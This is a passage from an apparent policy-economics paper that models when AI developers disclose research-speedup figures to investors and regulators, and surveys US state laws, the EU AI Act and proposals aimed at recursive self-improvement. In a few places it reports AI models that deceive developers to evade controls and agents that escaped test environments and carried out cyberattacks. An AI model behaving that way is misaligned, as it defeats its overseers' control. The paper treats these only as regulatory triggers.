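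A regulator can also announce its threshold. The model assumes that the developer knows K, which fits a published rule better than it fits a competitor with good reason to keep its plans private. Developers disclose less when they are uncertain about K. Suppose that in the worked case a developer thinks K is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. A developer that publishes 0.6 then has an even chance of losing 0.45, so it expects to keep 0.375. Solving for the silence price as before gives 0.434. Developers withhold everything below that and everything from about 0.55 to 0.88, and the share of silent types rises from 66% to 77%. Developers that would have published 0.58 under an announced threshold of 0.6 now stay silent. The June order, for which Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support, left developers to guess at K.

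An agency that can withdraw an order after a few weeks risks less by acting, so A is lower and so is its threshold. The developer also loses less from a temporary order, which lowers C. If A and C both halve and harm is proportional to capability, K falls to 0.3 and C to 0.225. The ranges in which firms stay silent then halve in width. Firms withhold news below 0.203 and from 0.3 to 0.428, so a third of types stay silent. If only C halves, it is below K/√2, no partial equilibrium exists, and every type publishes.

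A regulator has a reason to wait for better evidence when its order would be hard to withdraw, and a reason to hurry when the harm would be hard to reverse. Both considerations came up in October 2026, after the press obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, and that such a substantial power needs a meaningful legal standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that mistakes with frontier AI can be permanent, and that the government should block first and argue afterwards. In terms of the decision rule, Cimino is mainly concerned about A and Mowshowitz about D.

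Once the regulator has taken its one irreversible action against a developer, the developer has no more reason to hide anything from it. The figures the developer discloses afterward should be complete, but they come too late to inform the regulator's decision.

### Polluters, investors and environmental agencies

The idea of a political opponent is older than the AI case. *Corporate Disclosure of Environmental Liability Information* (Li, Richardson and Thornton, 1997) models a firm that may face large clean-up bills for its pollution and decides whether to disclose them. A capital market sets the firm's share price, and outside stakeholders can impose political costs on it. Like the developer in the worked case, the firm maximises its share value minus the political costs it expects.

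Unraveling fails there because the liabilities are uncertain and outsiders cannot tell whether the firm has an estimate of them, just as they may not know whether an AI developer has measured its speedup. In equilibrium, firms disclose liabilities up to some level and withhold larger ones.

Li and colleagues drew three hypotheses from the model. A firm is more likely to disclose if it tends to pollute heavily, if outsiders already know more about its liabilities, and if it faces less risk of political costs. They tested these on the accounting disclosures of firms selected from the records of Ontario's environment ministry, and found support for all three. Unlike the laboratory markets, this evidence concerns real firms with real money at stake, but it comes from a single province and from firms already in the ministry's files.

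A large liability lowers a polluter's share price and angers the public, so a polluter hides only large liabilities, and investors and the public both take its silence as a sign of one. An AI developer's investors, by contrast, welcome figures that alarm the regulator, so the Ontario data on polluters cannot test whether real firms withhold two separate ranges.

The hypothesis about political risk carries over most directly, since a higher C makes silence more attractive in both models. The hypothesis about outsiders' knowledge carries over if outsiders can tell that a developer has measured its speedup. Li and colleagues suggested publishing broad indicators of environmental performance, so that people would know what managers must know. Public benchmarks and outside evaluators could do the same for AI developers. In a related model, *A Theory of Environmental Risk Disclosure*, a polluter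 may give vaguer information to a stakeholder who starts out confident, which the disclosure game with an opponent cannot represent.

*Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures* presents evidence that companies also publish their environmental spending to manage political and regulatory exposure. Such spending reassures people who might otherwise act against the firm. An AI developer's closest equivalent is news about its safeguards, which the model leaves out.

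### Developers who ask for regulation

Anthropic did not become quieter after June 2026, as it should have if political risk always discouraged disclosure. It published its index of AI research in September, and Amodei followed with an essay proposing legislation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already reported in June that he wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* likewise asks for a federal framework that goes beyond voluntary commitments. Modeling regulators as opponents may seem odd when these companies are asking for regulation.

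Calling the regulator an opponent means only that C is positive, not that the regulator is hostile. A conscientious safety agency is an opponent if its order reduces the developer's sales, and the developer can think the agency is right and still prefer that it act against someone else. A developer can also consistently support a regulator's power and object to one use of it. In June, Anthropic objected to the order against its own models while saying, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

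The objection has more force if C is negative, as it could be if rules burden rivals more than they burden the developer. Suppose a rule costs a leading developer 0.10 in compliance but keeps out smaller competitors who would have taken 0.15 from the developer. Then C is −0.05, and a developer above the threshold gains by triggering the regulator's action.

Partial disclosure then disappears, leaving only full disclosure. Suppose that some types are silent and readers estimate their average value at P. If P is below K, every type worth more than P does better by publishing, since it gets its full value instead of P, plus the gain if it is worth at least K. If P is at or above K, the regulator acts on silence and every silent type collects the gain, but a type worth more than P still does better by publishing. In both cases, the types that stay silent average less than P, which contradicts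 the readers' estimate.

A negative C, meaning that regulation benefits the developer, also reverses the incentive to keep a figure just below the threshold. A developer just below it would prefer a slightly higher figure, so readers should check strong claims more carefully.

Several critics have accused Anthropic of wanting regulation for this reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, alleged in October 2025 a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). By regulatory capture he meant rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In August 2026 he compared the oversight Amodei wanted to a "DMV for AI", an office where models would queue for approval. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly charges that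 regulation would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors.

The version of the charge that is easiest to check concerns model size. *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic's lobbyists proposed to count a model as "frontier" if its training took 10²⁵ computing operations. Today's strongest models take about 10²⁷. A start-up that adapts an open model trained with 10²⁵ operations would then presumably be subject to all the rules. A hostile opinion piece on Hot Air adds that California and New York both set the threshold at 10²⁶. It also quotes Amodei, who denies that Anthropic ever intended to burden smaller companies and says that the rules it has supported fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller ones. The threshold in a draft bill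 is better evidence than either side's account of motives, but its effect on C also depends on how heavy the duties are for a company near 10²⁵.

Even a low threshold would give Anthropic only limited protection. Its closest American rivals, such as OpenAI and Google, can afford compliance too, and a US law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. A rule that slowed only American companies could hurt Anthropic more than having fewer start-up competitors would help it.

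Anthropic gives other reasons. Amodei argues that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom on safety, and that a careful company can lead others to improve by example but cannot solve the problem alone. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his view that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. It also describes a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which he says was not caused by a security incident.

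The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will bear costs when no law requires it to. Critics reply that the company missed its schedule and called the delay restraint, and outsiders cannot easily tell which is true. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share offering, and that bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as a model, are effective only because serious penalties back them.

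Both accounts of Anthropic's motives give C the same sign. A company that wants to slow down for safety's sake loses less if its rivals must slow down too, and one that wants to hold rivals back gains from a rule that binds them. Either company would publish a strong figure and ask for legislation, so readers cannot infer the motive from the publication.

The action the developer expects from the regulator matters more. An order against a single company, like the one in June, takes that company's products off the market while its rivals keep selling, so C is clearly positive. For an industry-wide law, C could be positive or negative. A developer may therefore publish a figure that helps the case for general rules while withholding evidence that could lead to an order against its own models.

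Critics on the safety side suspect a different kind of self-interest. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive over its draft, and Mowshowitz thought the burden of proof the draft placed on the Commerce Department favoured Anthropic's business interests. Cimino answered that the draft took its risk threshold from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. A company that helps write a rule can gain without harming its rivals, because a higher K or a larger A makes the regulator less likely ever to act.

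## What triggers action under AI rules

A company that helps write a rule has reason to care about K, because K determines whether the company ever loses anything under the rule. Most AI rules now in force have no K in the model's sense, since they apply regardless of what officials believe about a developer's capability. To find the rules that work like Wagenhofer's opponent, one can ask what triggers a rule, whether the regulator's belief about the developer matters, and what the developer then loses.

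A rule may start to apply because of the computing power used to build a model, the developer's revenue, an incident, or a judgement about what the model can do. A published speedup figure could make a rule apply to a developer only if the rule is of the last kind, called capability-triggered.

### Size thresholds in American state law

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to lawyers interviewed in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The binding rules for the most capable models come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

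California acted first, with Senate Bill 53 of September 2025. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). A model counts as "frontier" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its developer counts as "large" if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments each time it releases a new frontier model. If it fails to do either, misleads people about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million.

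New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, New York enacted it in December 2025 and amended it by March 2026 to match California's law closely. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that it covers only large frontier developers and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

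Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which closely mirrors the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It adds annual independent audits, which start in 2028 according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, these auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, while auditors under a federal draft would also judge whether the company is doing enough.

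These duties cost money, but they don't discourage a developer from publishing its speedup. Suppose compliance costs every covered company 0.05 in the worked case, whatever it publishes. A developer worth 0.8 then keeps 0.75 if it publishes, and a silent one keeps P − 0.05. The 0.05 cancels out of the comparison, so unraveling would still be complete if there were no other opponent. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many of these companies to comply with the strictest common standard, so the three laws may also cost less together than they would separately.

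SB 53 suggests why legislators prefer thresholds based on size. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Computing power and revenue meet these criteria fairly well, but a speedup figure does not, because the developer can only estimate it roughly, and only after using the model.

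### What California learns about internal use

Companies use models that speed up research internally, often before release, and SB 53 partly covers this use. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

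The public does not see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal assessments, but legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries exempt from the state's public records law.

The summaries also do not have to contain a speedup figure. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A developer could assess this risk without measuring how much faster its research has become.

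The office that receives the summaries has no power to stop a model. It may pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but the provision that allows this does not list the internal-use summaries. An agency that could impose a large C, such as the US Commerce Department, may therefore never see the summaries. An employee who works on risk can take evidence of a "specific and substantial danger" to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the developer is not allowed to retaliate. This makes silence a little less safe for a developer above the threshold than it is in the model.

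SB 53 also has a trigger for incidents, which developers must report within 15 days. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a high bar that covers only deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already happened. The legal text is slightly broader because it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A deception report doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, but the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has risen.

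Incident rules fit the disclosure game poorly because an event triggers them, while the firm's news in the game is its level of AI speedup. A developer with a very high speedup and no incident has nothing to report under these rules.

### Europe's judgement of capability

The European Union's AI Act uses both a compute threshold and regulators' judgement. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its benchmark results and level of autonomy.

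The Commission's belief about a model matters here in a way that California's does not. A company whose model took somewhat less than 10²⁵ operations to train has a reason to make it look weak, since a strong published result could lead the Commission to designate it. But the strongest models now take about a hundred times that much computing power. The developers reporting the largest speedups are already far above the threshold, so publishing a figure does not change their status.

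The Commission's beliefs about a model matter again after designation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk and, where necessary, have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

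The Act's preamble, which explains the rules but imposes no duties, lists models "training other models" among the risks that deserve attention. This is as close as the enacted rules come to recursive self-improvement. An official who believed that a company's models were about to build their own successors could cite this phrase to justify an evaluation, but the Act sets no level of speedup at which anyone has to act.

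Europe requires developers to report directly to regulators, while California's transparency reports go to the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). If the European Commission used its powers to obtain a speedup figure, the developer would no longer have a reason to hide it from investors, but the Commission would first have to think to request it.

### Proposals aimed at acceleration

California's government has proposed the most direct American limits so far. In September 2026, after cyberattacks by AI agents that had escaped from test environments, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend changes to the law. The resulting proposal, which he presented on November 18, would let the state cap the "development and use" of recursive self-improvement, according to the announcement carried by Random Lengths News. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they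 use to automate AI development and report critical incidents within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The recommendations also include an emergency shutdown power. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, courts would review it afterwards, and officials would have to lift it once the danger passed. The recommendations are not binding until the Legislature acts, and its members return to Sacramento on December 7.

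A standard of compelling evidence would make the power hard to use against a silent developer. In the main partial equilibrium of the worked case, about 39% of silent firms are above the threshold. A regulator who feared a catastrophe might want to act on that probability, but it would not meet even a "more likely than not" standard. Officials would need positive evidence from auditors, employees or the developer itself.

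The standard resembles the one in the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams (2026), says the draft would have limited the government to blocking models that pose imminent catastrophic harm, and would have overridden some state laws. The main difference is that in California the developer would have to seek an injunction against an order already in force, while under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have had to ask a court before blocking a model.

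Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. During that time, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic's wait for its own models is 14 days. The essay also proposes that regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set these thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values.

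The more a new model would speed up research, the more progress its developer loses by waiting. If the model would have doubled the pace of research, a 75-day wait loses as much progress as 75 days of work at the old pace. If it would have added a tenth, the loss is about a week of that work. A waiting period therefore sets back developers with the strongest news the most, whereas Wagenhofer's opponent imposes the same loss, C, on every firm it acts against. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed periods are still too short, and that nothing in the proposal would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

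Other proposals are milder. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the federal government to look more closely at how developers use AI to build new models, DiMolfetta reported. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends first preparing thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a developer passed one, the government would give it incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safer work. These thresholds correspond to K in the model, but C could be small under this plan.

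The harshest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules. The pause would apply to every advanced developer, regardless of what officials thought of that developer, so it would not punish anyone for publishing. The ban would depend on a judgement of capability, as would Khanna's planned bill against self-improving AI.

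A fiscal estimate published by the California Attorney General describes an older proposal for a state ballot measure that would require developers to notify a commission of planned "capability expansions". The commission could delay these expansions in limited circumstances. Fines could reach 20% of a company's California revenue.

| Rule | Status | What sets it off | Does the regulator's belief matter? | What the developer loses |
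|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force | more than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | yes, for designation and for orders about a model | up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possibly the model's place on the market |
| California SB 53 | in force | more than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue; incidents | hardly | up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | from January 2027 | size, much as in California | hardly | up to $1 million, then $3 million |
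| Illinois SB 315 | enacted; audits from 2028 | size, much as in California | hardly | the cost of audits and compliance |
| California shutdown power | recommendation | evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | yes | use of the model until the danger passes |
| California cap on recursive self-improvement | recommendation | use of AI to build AI, at an unspecified level | probably | some of its automated research |
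| Amodei's waiting period | essay | a much more capable new model | yes, on "much more capable" and on extensions | 60 to 90 days of using the model in capability research |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | essay | capability that outruns safety | yes | permission to train or release |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation framework | proposal | use of AI in developing models | no | its choice of what to tell the government |
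| Sanders–Casar bill | introduced | AI beyond human ability; for the pause, any advanced development | yes for the ban, no for the pause | the right to build the system |

### Which rules have an opponent in them

Size is the main trigger in the enacted American state laws, and penalties aimed specifically at AI acceleration are still proposals. Several new bills unrelated to acceleration also use a size test. The federal FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, uses the 10²⁶ threshold, as did a Utah bill that died in the state senate this year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks, which extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

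In February 2026 Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* observed that no specific legal constraints governed what American developers could do with systems that result from recursive self-improvement. That is still true of the statutes, but developers do have an opponent, for two reasons.

The European Commission can already act as an opponent, though it has stated no threshold for acceleration. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models used none of the laws in the table, since export controls require no AI-specific trigger. A developer weighing its disclosures in late 2026 has more to fear from general powers like these than from SB 53. Their K is also harder to determine, since no legislature has written it down.

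SB 53 contains capability thresholds, but each developer sets its own. The developer's framework must define the levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and describe what the company will do about it, and breaking the framework is a violation. A company that crosses one of its thresholds therefore takes on obligations that it wrote itself. Companies' published thresholds for automated research work the same way. A developer can limit these obligations by making only modest commitments in the framework, which the state enforces. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and worries that companies will submit one document for the law and actually follow another.

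Amodei's capability thresholds are closest to the model's opponent, because an agency would set a level and block developers above it. But the agency would also consider safety, so two developers with the same speedup could get different decisions if one had better safeguards. A developer might therefore publish a high speedup and still avoid C by also publishing evidence that the risk is under control. The model leaves this out because its firm can publish only one number.

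Federal audits could move in the same direction. According to Transformer, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have auditors judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, and an aide to Trahan said the bill they planned to introduce would require companies to do what the auditors thought necessary. The size threshold would still determine which companies are audited, but a company's losses would then depend on what the auditor believed, so the opponent in the model would become a private auditor.

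Congress may not pass any of this. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. He thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and shutdown powers might attract enough votes from both parties, but rules strong enough to slow development do not yet have the votes.

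Congress is also divided over how a federal law should affect state laws. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a December 1 panel, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a provision that would override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". If Congress adopted that provision, it could keep the federal size threshold and stop California from adding its own capability trigger.

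### No agreed definition of recursive self-improvement

A rule aimed at recursive self-improvement must define the term, and the people proposing such rules define it differently. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, uses it for the point at which AI fully automates AI research and development. Newsom's announcement similarly describes a model that can design its successor "without human input". *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, applies the term as soon as AI systems begin contributing to their own improvement. Amodei has used it in more than one way. In September, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was already "starting to happen", though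 not yet autonomously, and in November he proposed speed limits to prevent the full form.

The effect of California's proposal depends on which definition applies. The governor's wording would let the state cap a process that needs no human input. CalMatters describes the same recommendation as allowing limits on "the use of AI to design AI", which large developers already do every day. Sarma and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so the governor's wording would currently cover no company, while CalMatters' would cover every leading one.

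Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear and enforceable definition, he is not sure what a ban would prohibit. This is a serious objection to the bans, and it also affects the disclosure game, because K may be unclear to the regulator as well as to the developer.

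Neither the strict nor the loose definition would create a withheld band if everyone knew which one applied. Under the strict definition, K lies above every existing developer, so nobody loses C and ordinary unraveling follows. Under the loose definition, K lies at the bottom of the scale, so the regulator acts against every developer, silent or not. C then has no effect on the choice to disclose, just as the cost of complying with SB 53 has none. The same holds if developers don't know which of the two definitions a court will choose, since their expected loss still doesn't depend on what they publish.

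Definitions in between, such as a rule against AI doing "most" of the research, cause the trouble. In the worked case, uncertainty about K within the range 0.5 to 0.7 raised the share of types that say nothing from 66% to 77%. If developers think K is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75, about 90% of types say nothing in the main partial equilibrium.

Still more uncertainty about the threshold K reverses the result. Suppose K could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A developer that publishes a figure higher by 0.1 then gains 0.1 in price and raises the probability that the regulator acts by 0.1, which costs it 0.045 on average. Publishing a higher figure always brings a net gain, so firms with better news than the average silent firm publish, and unraveling continues down to the firms with the worst news. With evenly spread uncertainty, the result reverses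 once the range of possible thresholds is wider than C.

This is not an argument for vague laws. Developers would expect the threshold to be near whatever level had recently alarmed politicians, rather than think every level equally likely. A regulator without a definition might also base its threshold on the first detailed figure that a developer published. The first company to publish would then help set the threshold for everyone, including itself, so it would have a reason to wait for a rival to go first. The model does not include this incentive.

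A rule could avoid the term altogether by making developers evaluate an internal model before they use it to build its successor. Lorica finds this more practical, but he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one by one will fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become.

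California's proposed disclosure of the computing power used to automate AI development would be easier to check, because an auditor could compare the figure with a company's records. The company would also know the figure in advance. But computing power is an input to research and may be a poor guide to speed. One developer could spend a lot of it on automated experiments that lead nowhere, while another got most of its speedup from a coding model that used very little.

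## Weak news: saying that capability is below the threshold

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic has repeatedly written that its models are below the thresholds its safety policy sets for automated AI research. Such a statement reassures a regulator, but investors also learn from it that AI is speeding up the company's research less than they may have hoped. Why would a developer publish it?

In the worked case, with a threshold K of 0.6 and a regulatory cost C of 0.45, whether a developer below the threshold publishes its capability depends mainly on investors. The regulator leaves silent developers alone, so a developer with capability 0.5 gets no better treatment from the regulator by publishing. It publishes because investors then pay 0.5 instead of the 0.406 they pay for a silent developer. A developer with capability 0.2 stays silent because publishing would lower its price to 0.2.

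A developer has reason to reassure the regulator only if silence would alarm it. Beyer and Guttman (2010), in *Voluntary disclosure, disclosure bias and real effects*, include Wagenhofer's model among those in which managers publish bad news to deter competitors or regulators. That fits the full disclosure equilibrium when C is larger than K, because readers can then assume that a silent firm is exactly at the threshold. But full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium once a developer has to pay to be believed.

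### Paying to be believed

Wagenhofer's model assumes that whatever a firm publishes is true. Suijs makes the same assumption and cites auditing as one way to make a disclosure credible. The auditor's fee is the verification cost, V.

Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) has such a fee but no opponent. A firm worth y that publishes pays the fee V and keeps y − V, so firms with weak news stay silent. Suppose y is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and every firm with y below some cutoff d stays silent. Investors then pay a silent firm the average value of the silent firms, d/2. The firm at the cutoff is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so d − V = d/2, which gives d = 2V. With V = 0.1, firms below 0.2 stay silent and the rest publish. If V is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes. The fee therefore stops unraveling before firms with weak news publish.

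Suijs put both costs into one game and found that any positive V rules out full disclosure. When C is smaller than K, full disclosure would mean that the weakest firm pays an auditor to prove that it is the weakest. It would do better to stay silent, because readers could not think any worse of it. When C is larger than K, the firm exactly at the threshold has the same reason to stay silent.

Adding the fee to the worked case makes publishing less attractive to every type of firm. In the main partial equilibrium, the silence price P now solves P² + (K − P)² = V² + (C + V)², and firms withhold everything below P + V and everything from K to P + V + C.

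| Verification cost V | Withheld below the threshold | Withheld from the threshold up | Share of types that stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.406 | 0.600 to 0.856 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.436 | 0.600 to 0.886 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.540 | 0.600 to 0.990 | 93% |
| 0.10 | everything | everything | 100% |

The fee's effect compounds, because each firm that goes silent to save it raises the payoff from silence and tempts the next firm to do the same. At V = 0.1, total silence is the only equilibrium. The regulator estimates every developer at 0.5 and does nothing. Without a fee, total silence could not be an equilibrium, because firms between the average and the threshold could gain by speaking. With the fee, the most capable of these firms, just below 0.6, would be left with just under 0.5 after paying the auditor, while silence brings 0.5.

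So a verification cost on its own makes statements of the form "we are below the threshold" rarer.

### When silence alarms the regulator

The result changes if C is large. Suppose only firms from K up to some cutoff d stay silent. Readers then know that a silent firm is above the threshold, so the regulator acts, and investors value the firm at (K + d)/2 − C.

1. A firm at or above K loses C whether it publishes or not, so it compares only its news with the fee. It stays silent if y − V is less than (K + d)/2.
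2. The firm at the cutoff is indifferent, so d − V = (K + d)/2, which gives d = K + 2V. The average silent firm is worth K + V.
3. A firm below K keeps y − V if it publishes and K + V − C if it does not.
4. The weakest firm, worth nothing, has the most to gain from silence. It publishes if −V is at least K + V − C, which means that C is at least K + 2V. Every other firm below K then publishes too.

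With K = 0.6 and V = 0.1, the withheld band runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and C must be at least 0.8. The table gives the payoffs when C is exactly 0.8.

| y | Payoff from publishing | Payoff from silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | publish |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | publish |
| 0.59 | 0.49 | −0.10 | publish |
| 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.10 | silent |
| 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.10 | silent |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.10 | publish |

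Firms disclose all weak news, down to zero, and all news from 0.8 up, which is the exact form of the claim that they disclose both weak and very strong news. This outcome is ideal for the regulator, which acts against every developer above the threshold and none below it.

The condition on C is strict because investors value a silent firm at 0.7 before subtracting the loss. A developer worth nothing is therefore tempted to stay silent and pass for a dangerous one, and only a loss of at least 0.8 deters it. If C is between about 0.69 and 0.8, the weakest firms, at most the bottom 1% of the scale, also stay silent. If C is below 0.69, no equilibrium exists in which this regulator acts on silence.

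A loss of 0.8 is more than the entire value of a developer at the threshold. A smaller fee relaxes the condition only slightly, since C still has to exceed K. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, and nothing suggests that it cost the company most of its value. A permanent ban on a developer's best models might cause a loss close to that size. The pattern in which developers disclose both weak and very strong news therefore requires much harsher regulators than today's.

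Even with C = 0.8, total silence remains an equilibrium at these numbers. Suijs's conditions allow it when K is above 0.5 and at most 0.6 and C is at least 0.4. Every developer would prefer total silence, since each gets 0.5 there and no type gets more than that in the equilibrium with the band. Which equilibrium results depends on readers' starting beliefs. If they begin by estimating a silent firm's capability at 0.65, the regulator acts, the estimate rises to 0.675 in the next round, and it settles at 0.7. If they begin at 0.5, no developer has a reason to speak and the estimate stays there.

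A regulator who responds to probability would remove the ambiguity. When every developer is silent, 40% of them are above the threshold, so a regulator who acts at a probability of 25% would act against all of them. Weak developers would then disclose, despite the burden, to clear themselves. With C = 0.8, the only equilibrium left is the one with the band from 0.6 to 0.8. A developer that publishes weak news to reassure the government is therefore assuming that the government treats missing information as a danger sign and can do the developer great harm.

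### Publishing bad news to prevent bad investment

Kumar, Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011), in *Voluntary Disclosures, Corporate Control, and Investment*, also find that firms publish only extremely good and extremely bad news, but their model has no opponent and no threshold. A manager may or may not know the quality, q, of the firm's investment opportunities, and outsiders cannot tell whether the manager knows. A controlling shareholder then decides how much to invest. The manager cares about the share price right after the investment and, to some degree, about the firm's long-term value.

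If the manager hides bad news, the shareholder invests too much. In the model, the best investment rises with the square of q, and investing for an estimate Q instead of the true q loses value in proportion to (Q − q)². Hiding the news raises the share price in proportion to Q² − q². A manager who puts weight w on long-term value and 1 − w on the price therefore withholds news between (2w − 1)·Q and Q, and publishes everything else. With Q = 0.5 and w = 0.8, the manager withholds news between 0.3 and 0.5. If w is 0.5 or less, the lower end of this range reaches zero, and the manager publishes only news above Q.

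The loss from bad investment grows with the square of the gap, so it outweighs the higher price only when the news is very bad. A developer with a trivial speedup might therefore publish the figure to stop its shareholders from paying for a huge training run that depended on AI doing much of the research.

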